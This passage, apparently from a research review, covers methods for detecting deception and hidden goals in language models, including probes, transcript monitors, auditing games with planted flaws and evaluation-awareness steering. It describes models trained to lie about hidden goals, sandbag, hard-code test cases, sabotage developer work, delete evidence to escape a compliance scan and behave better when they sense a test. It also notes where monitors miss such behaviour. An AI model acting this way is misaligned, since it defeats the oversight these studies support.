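| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to mislead the user about itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender, which its training taught it | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 0.31 | 0.82 |
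| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe scored a truthful response higher than a lie 87% of the time. Reversing the probe's output would give 0.87 on that test set, but only 0.16 on the Convincing Game, so a tester would need to know which kind of lie to expect. More complicated probes and sparse autoencoder features did not help consistently.

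The last column shows that the activations do contain information that separates the lies from the honest responses. That information may reflect an accidental difference, such as a topic that comes up more often among the lies, rather than dishonesty.

### Whether the model is lying

All these scores depend on the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks examples anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Evaluators need such examples to test whether a detector works on the cases that worry them most.

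A false statement isn't enough to show that a model is being deceptive, because the model may be wrong or may have learned a reflex. For example, researchers can train a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice, but that doesn't mean the model is trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare such reflexes to an opossum playing dead.

Role-play is another common source of supposed lies. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but its answer also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would count this as dishonest, though a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying to the reader. Insider Trading has the same problem, since its prompt casts the model as a trading bot named Alpha.

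Instructed lying is also hard to interpret. In an early version of a harm-pressure test, the prompt stated that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon and required a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate. This looks more like a compromise between refusing and following the format than an attempt to deceive.

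A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake.

Poor labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. If a model's role-played responses are labeled as deceptive, a probe that doesn't flag them may be working correctly, and one that scores well may be detecting fiction.

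### Attempts to get better labels

One remedy is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. Such statements are easier to collect, and a model that lies strategically will often make them. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether to count statements made during role-play. A detector built this way would also miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

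Researchers can instead label a response as deceptive when its chain of thought contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but it labels deceptive responses as honest when the model doesn't write down its plan. If all the deceptive examples contain written plans, a probe may learn to recognise the plans rather than the deception, and the test can't show whether it would catch a model that deceives without writing one.

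Studying agents in realistic settings could help, because their actions may contradict what they say. But real incidents have many possible explanations, and some may again be trained reflexes. Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but confirming it would require the missing examples of strategic lies.

The remaining option is to train a belief into the model and teach it to deny that belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For example, some of these assume the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

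To check that the belief was more than a memorised reply, the researchers made requests that depended on it only indirectly. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", a model that believed the user was female used the feminine form "allée". The models built on the newer Qwen acted on the trained gender in 78% of such cases. The researchers discarded runs in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

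The researchers reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on models trained to lie. Another probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

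The Goldowsky-Dill probe did poorly on the trained liars partly because its threshold was set on ordinary chat and did not suit these conversations. Its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. The probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, made the model keep the user's gender secret, so its weakness seems to come at least partly from the kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version (0.85), so training probably made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

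When 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters were prompted to lie, all the detectors tended to do better on the more capable models, so model size doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

### Probes against a second model

The main alternative to a probe is a second model that reads the transcript and judges whether anything is wrong. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from FAR.AI, compared the two on large open models. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts something established earlier in the conversation or, in some cases, a well-known fact. This makes lies easy to label without investigating each model's beliefs. The study's best probes are larger than a linear probe and combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

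The test gave agents an ordinary task and a secret instruction to also do something else. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answer "Yes" and then "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

On SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of simulated tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best transcript reader. The difference was larger when the false positive rate was held to 1%. At that rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after turning to its secret task than Kimi K3, a large open model, caught by reading the transcript. The probe also took far less compute to run.

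This comparison favours the probes in several ways. The readers saw the agents' actions but not their chain of thought, which real monitors often use. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse as monitors than the best open models, but only because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes read the activations of a model that had the secret instruction in its context. They can't have been detecting only the instruction, since the negative cases included steps the same agents took before acting on it. But an agent that develops a bad goal without being told to might be harder for probes to detect.

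Probes have a clearer advantage when the text contains no evidence of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues took models with hidden goals, including several trained by Cooney and colleagues, and asked each about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. A model can deny both in the same words, so someone reading the transcript without the chain of thought can't tell which denial is false. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths, which may not have believed it had the goal when asked.

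A simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This method needs access to the model's output probabilities but not its activations, so the experiment shows that the transcript alone is insufficient, but not that a probe is necessary.

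*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, also from FAR.AI, adds that a transcript reader must be both capable and trustworthy. FAR.AI trained a version of Gemma that correctly flagged most dangerous answers but labeled its own answers about biological weapons safe. In another demonstration, a model wrote a program that worked only for the one test case it had seen, then defended this as practical. A small monitor model accepted the argument despite a warning about that trick. A linear probe can't be persuaded in this way because it has no preferences and doesn't follow arguments.

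FAR.AI develops such probes but acknowledges that transcript readers may handle unfamiliar situations better because they start with broad knowledge of the world. A transcript reader also needs no labelled examples of lying, works on models whose activations are unavailable, and can point to the suspicious passage. That makes it the better choice when the evidence is in the model's actions or chain of thought. A probe is more useful for screening many transcripts with little compute, or when the model's text shows no sign of deception.

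A probe on one model can also be used to check another model's transcripts for deception. The *AgentDecept* probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as GLM processed transcripts of Google's Gemini at work. This required no access to Gemini's activations, but the probe could detect only what GLM inferred from the text, so it would miss anything Gemini left out.

### Ranking transcripts and certifying a model

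Whether a probe is good enough depends on how common deception is and what the evaluator does with the score. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 transcripts, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
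| **Total** | **1,094** | **98,906** | **100,000** |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 8.7%, are right. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2%, 6.8% of flags would be right. For half the flags to be right at a 95% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

A precision of 8.7% is very good for choosing which transcripts to review. People would read 1,094 transcripts instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, as long as something in the transcript or the agent's files lets them confirm a lie. They could also start with the highest scores and stop when they ran out of time. Acting on the flags automatically would be a mistake, because more than nine in ten would be false.

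Long tasks make false alarms more likely if the probe scores each step separately, as in the agent tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues. If each step has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Certifying a model as honest is much harder. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a completely honest model would produce about 1,000 flags in 100,000 transcripts, and the model in the table produces 1,094. If the rate were 1.1% instead, the honest model would produce about 1,100. An evaluator therefore can't use the number of flags to tell the two models apart without knowing the false-positive rate very precisely.

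An evaluator could instead ask the model directly whether it has a hidden goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has one and would lie about it. If the probe catches 95% of such lies with 1% false positives, an unflagged denial lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the probe catches only 5% of them, with the same false-positive rate, the chance is still 9.6%. The second probe's balanced accuracy would be 0.52, the same as Cooney and colleagues found. Asking again would help little if the probe misses that kind of lie every time.

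A probe's result can also depend on who seems to be asking. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not believe it has the goal. An evaluator who tested the model only as a free user would find no sign of a lie, even though the model promotes the provider to business customers.

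## Blind trials on models with planted behaviours

Deception probes look for one known kind of flaw, but someone checking a new model usually doesn't know what flaw to look for, or whether there is one. Researchers test methods for this task with auditing games, in which one team secretly trains a flaw into a model and a second team, the auditors, tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it can check the auditors' guesses, and the success rate over many games measures how well the auditors' tools work.

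In the sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the auditors knew what kind of flaw to look for and had to decide which models had it. In most other auditing games the model certainly has a flaw, and the auditors have to work out what it is.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden objective, reward-model sycophancy, and to conceal it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models mistakenly give high scores to some answers that people dislike. A chatbot with this objective tries to get high scores from the reward model, even with answers that people dislike.

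*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted behaviour. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contributed, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams inspecting which features were active. But SAEs were only one of several techniques. Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box trick, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may give it away when it writes as the user. To find out how much SAEs add to such tricks, researchers would have to run the same audit many times with SAEs and many times without.

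Human auditors can't repeat a blind trial on the same models, because once they know the answer they are no longer blind. Taylor and colleagues give this as one reason their sandbagging game could not produce error rates. They also warn that a technique that works after the game, when everyone knows which models are guilty, might not have helped the auditors during it.

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with agents. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

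### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need a particular context.

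The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, again in two ways. The team collected conversations in which a model had confessed and used another model to rewrite the answers without the confession. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as negative examples, and its models confessed less. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

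The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and write its system prompt. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team tested 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with one extra tool each:

- The four plain black-box tools were prefilling (forcing the answer to begin with chosen words), user sampling (Marks and colleagues' trick), text completion (having the model continue a raw text outside any chat), and summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing agent.
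- The three scaffolded tools were versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results.
- The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAE features, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which converts an activation from partway through the model into the words it would predict.

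The agent audited every model 16 times in every configuration, which comes to 896 audits per configuration. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
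| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

No white-box tool came close to the scaffolded ones overall. How much they helped depended on how the team had trained the target. The next table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone:

| Behaviour planted with | Confessions suppressed with | Change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
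| Transcripts | SFT | within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

On the models in the last two rows, the agent did better on average without white-box tools. This is surprising because one might expect those tools to help most here: the models learned through KTO not to confess in words, but nobody trained them to hide anything from a tool that reads activations.

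The models trained on transcripts and with KTO were hard for every method. The agent performed worse with any of nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and the best tool improved its score by only 2.1 points over chat alone.

### Why the scaffolded tools did best

The plain and scaffolded versions of a tool use the same technique, so the difference of about 20 points comes from how the agent used it. Agents with plain text completion did not call it at all in two thirds of their audits. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. A scaffolded tool varies the attempts itself, and a single call with no instructions can return 100 different ones.

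The behaviour towards Anthropic's researchers shows why variety matters, because an agent that never claims to work for Anthropic will never see it. Scaffolded user sampling made the target write messages as a user, and some of the users it invented claimed to be from Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and compared the answers. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one target and 14 of 16 of another. None of the white-box tools helped find it.

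The benchmark also favours scaffolded text completion, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw tends to write more of them. The tool found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Flaws that arise by accident don't come with thousands of documents describing them, so the tool would probably lose this advantage on them.

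The tools also had different budgets. Tool outputs did not count towards the 25,000-token limit, so scaffolding gave the agent a second model's work and up to 100 extra answers per call outside the limit. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools took no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, so an agent that suspected a bias about AI regulation could not use them on a question about that topic.

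Interpretability tools still helped on some targets. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 audits. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so the information could also be obtained without reading the activations.

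Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The scores therefore measure how often a tool helps to find an existing flaw, but not how often it would lead an auditor to report a flaw in a model that has none.

### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, because running hundreds of audits for each small change to a tool would have been too expensive. In one test, they put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked a model for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well in such tests barely helped the agent or made it worse, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

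One cause is that the agent underuses some tools, as with plain text completion. Another is that some tools distract it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they had not learned, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. On models trained with documents and SFT, honesty steering lowered the agent's score by 11 points. The Petri summaries changed what the agent looked for. With them, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

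The agent also failed to draw the right conclusions from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers for the known test cases. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew the answer would recognise these as a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described another model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

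Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of this gap to close as agents improve, which is plausible because their agent ran on a small model. But the human auditors in the sandbagging game also failed to act on a strong signal from their probes. Researchers who show only that a tool's output contains the answer therefore haven't tested whether an auditor will act on it, which both people and agents have failed to do.

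### Pando and equal budgets

A white-box tool can also look more useful than it is. If an auditor with an SAE finds a flaw that an auditor without one misses, the SAE may have revealed something hidden, or it may have prompted the auditor to ask a question that would have made the model explain itself anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls for it.

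The models make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, such as whether to buy a car based on details like its colour and horsepower. A decision tree, a short series of tests on up to four of the fields, determines the correct answer. The researchers generated random trees and fine-tuned the small open model Gemma 2 2B until it followed each tree on more than 95% of validation cases.

The models also differed in what they learned to write about their own decisions. A third learned to explain the true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule that used entirely different fields. In one safety scenario, for example, a model that decides by whether logging is off might attribute its decision to the user's access to tools. There were 720 models in all, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four tree sizes and three kinds of explanation.

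Every auditor saw the same ten inputs with the model's decisions. One language model, GPT-5.1, guessed the rule from these and from the output of at most one tool, and a second applied the guessed rule to the other 90 inputs. Since everything else stayed fixed, any difference in accuracy had to come from the tool. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference:

A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

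Here A is the best accuracy any auditor could reach with the listed information, D is the set of examples, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. The term I measures how much W reveals about the model's decision Y on a new input X to someone who already has D and V. If a tool adds 0.02 nats of information, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it only repeats what the explanation already reveals, I is zero and accuracy does not improve.

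These are the average accuracies in per cent, each with a margin of about 2 points either way at 90% confidence:

| What the auditor had besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
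| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. When it gave no explanation, relevance patching added 4.7 points over the ten examples alone, and plain gradients added 2.9. When it gave a false explanation, they added 3.7 and 2.6 points. Gradients here measure how much a small change in each field would shift the model between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. None of the other white-box methods in the table reliably improved on the ten examples alone.

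Relevance patching was much better at finding which fields mattered than at recovering the whole rule. It raised the score for naming the right fields to 78.4 out of 100, from 61.6 without an explanation. To predict decisions, the auditor also needed the exact thresholds, such as the risk level above which the answer changed, and ten examples often weren't enough to determine them. With only three examples, relevance patching's advantage in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

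Zhong and colleagues also checked what the tools' scores depended on. Beyond what a field's name and value explained, whether the field belonged to the rule explained 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching scores and 2.3% of the variation in logit lens scores. The field's name alone explained 46.8% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly showed which field the model was reading, while relevance patching showed which fields changed the decision.

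The gains look smaller compared with another baseline in the study, a simple program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It had no access to the model's internals, but it relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, close to the gradient methods' scores. Real auditors don't know the form of the rule, but unlike the auditors in Pando, they can choose their own questions. With only black-box access, they could change one field at a time and see whether the decision changes, which would give them much of what the gradients measure.

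### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Zhong and colleagues argue that simple planted flaws are useful even if they are unrealistic, because a tool that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. The argument holds only if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones in every respect that matters.

There is good evidence that planted behaviours are easier to find in one respect. Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model intensively on one behaviour, leaves traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text. An auditor can therefore look for active concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that this strategy reveals the secret word in models trained to keep one, and that similar strategies work on the model from Marks and colleagues' game.

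To study behaviours that had not been planted, Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviours that ordinary models showed on real users' prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Experiments like this let them identify the causes of behaviours without training a model to show them.

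Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict, from the transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

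This is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless for natural flaws. Opus had to judge a proposed cause, whereas an auditor in a game has to think of one. Every cause in the study was also in the prompt, where Opus could read it. An objective that a model learned in training and never mentions might more closely resemble a planted flaw.

The training method used to plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools find it. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the method that made one quirk easiest to find often didn't do so for another. Adding unrelated training data,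 a common suggestion for making a planted flaw more realistic, made the quirks harder to find in some cases and easier in others.

Their most realistic method put the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding a stage afterwards. An activation oracle identified these quirks 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. The oracle averaged 16.3% on models that had learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Most of the stronger results for any tool also depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and a frontier model often has no suitable counterpart.

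All this suggests that blind trials make white-box tools look better than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the trials can also make these tools look worse than they are. Narrow training can damage a model, and a damaged model may be harder to interpret. They retested 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation and found that these had lost some of their general ability to chat. A classifier could also easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's. In one example, a model asked to explain its decision wrote nothing.

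Wang and colleagues retrained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to prefer one. The new versions followed the same rules but stayed closer to the original Gemma. The logit lens tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models that recovered more of their knowledge and chat ability. It may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because of how the models were trained. Training also caused a problem in AuditBench, where an error in the KTO data taught many models to write the user's next message after their own. Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain those models and repeat the experiments.

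More realistic models were not always easier to interpret, though. Wang and colleagues also trained models to give biased medical answers, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with that bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of it in those that kept more medical knowledge. Among models biased about women, the lens revealed less of the bias in those that kept more of their chat ability. These are all correlations, so a third factor, such as how hard the researchers trained each model, may explain them.

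The two lines of research disagree partly because they define a realistic model differently. Szablewski and colleagues mean a model that acquired its flaw in a realistic way, while Wang and colleagues mean one that still works like the original apart from the flaw. A naturally flawed frontier model would meet both conditions, but almost none of the models in these benchmarks do, so it is hard to tell even whether the benchmarks' scores are too high or too low.

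### A blind trial of a developer's own audit

Trials on small open models give little idea of how well a company's own pre-release audit works. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The other two were benign.

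The audit was behavioural. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does this job in real audits had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the benign ones.

The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but its overall reports on the other two left those findings out. Those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs.

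Five models are too few to establish an error rate. An auditor who caught only half of all sabotaging models would still catch all three one time in eight, and one who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both one time in four. The result does show that the audit can find sabotage, at least when a model makes no effort to hide it.

A blind trial is most informative when the auditors fail, because if an audit misses planted sabotage, its finding nothing in another model is little evidence that the model is safe. When the auditors succeed, the trial shows only that they can find flaws about as easy to bring out as the planted ones. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models were easy to expose. They had no training in concealment, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic,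 which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

The team suggests three harder kinds of model for future trials: one that sabotages tasks by doing them slightly badly, one trained to hide its aims, and one that detects the audit and behaves well until it ends.

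## Evaluation awareness in pre-release assessments

Before releasing a model, Anthropic checks whether its good behaviour depends on detecting that it is being tested. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers have suppressed internal representations connected with being tested, then rerun alignment evaluations to see whether the model misbehaves more. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased, mostly by modest amounts, and the models still behaved better than earlier ones. These results are less reassuring if the suppression left much of the models' awareness of being tested in place.

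### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 includes reports from two outside testers, who both found that an early version often mentioned being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's invented scenarios, it did so unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo found that it referred unambiguously to a test 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. These figures come from different scenarios and use different definitions, so only comparisons within one tester's results are very informative.

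When the institute directly asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier Claude models. It may have differed from them mainly in how readily it mentioned tests, and less in how well it recognised them.

Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model had not voiced. One method compares Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 through their logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

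amplified logits = new + α × (new − old)

At α = 0, the amplified model is the same as Sonnet 4.5. Setting α = 1 doubles every difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so a token that scores 2 in Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5 scores 4 in the amplified model. The amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and often did so earlier. Sonnet 4.5 worked through one scenario without remarking on it, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Sonnet 4.5 may already have been inclined towards that thought, but amplifying a new habit would produce more of it in any case.

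For the suppression experiments, the researchers chose 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, including four that had grown more active on misalignment tests during training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The other four directions came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real". The researchers steered against each direction at every token and ran the model on tests that offer it a chance to misbehave. Anthropic reported these results, as shares of the prompts in each test:

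| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, direction suppressed | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Honeypots are scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan could expose its misconduct, and that for a short time it could delete the evidence without the system logging the deletion. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. With a direction associated with testing suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness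 of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave on these prompts, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. Mentions of a test fell less, and the model took no misaligned actions. Disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the increase in such actions, at least for the SAE features. The control is weaker for the directions made from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length.

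The directions might represent ethics as well as evaluation awareness, in which case subtracting them would make the model behave less ethically whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because none of its prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour. Feng and colleagues later found evidence of a direct effect on refusal in an open model, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

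According to Transformer, Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounts for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement over earlier models. The size of that portion is unclear. On the honeypots, steering with the most effective direction raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour roughly three quarters of the way to Sonnet 4's. On research sabotage, the effect was a few per cent, a small part of a gap of more than 40 points. The honeypot figure may be too high, because it comes from the best of 14 directions and the researchers tuned the steering strength to maximise the effect, or too low if the steering left some awareness in place.

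Steering raised misbehaviour more in an earlier snapshot of the model than in the final one, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic inferred that the final model had also improved in ways unrelated to awareness. But for almost all the directions, steering also stopped the earlier snapshot from mentioning tests altogether. Misbehaviour may have risen less in the final model partly because the same steering suppressed less of its awareness.

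In longer conversations with an automated auditor, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, clearly more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. No direction made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic suspected a benign mechanism, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even so, the model would not get the same reminder during real use.

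### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Suppression shows what a representation does when researchers remove it, but not how often the model recognises a test in silence. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic also had the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which describes activations in English. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers record an activation h at one token, in a middle-to-late layer of the model they are studying.
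2. The verbaliser, a language model, receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor, a second model, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since it can compute how each of its weights affects the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to a small error earn a higher reward. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

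FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

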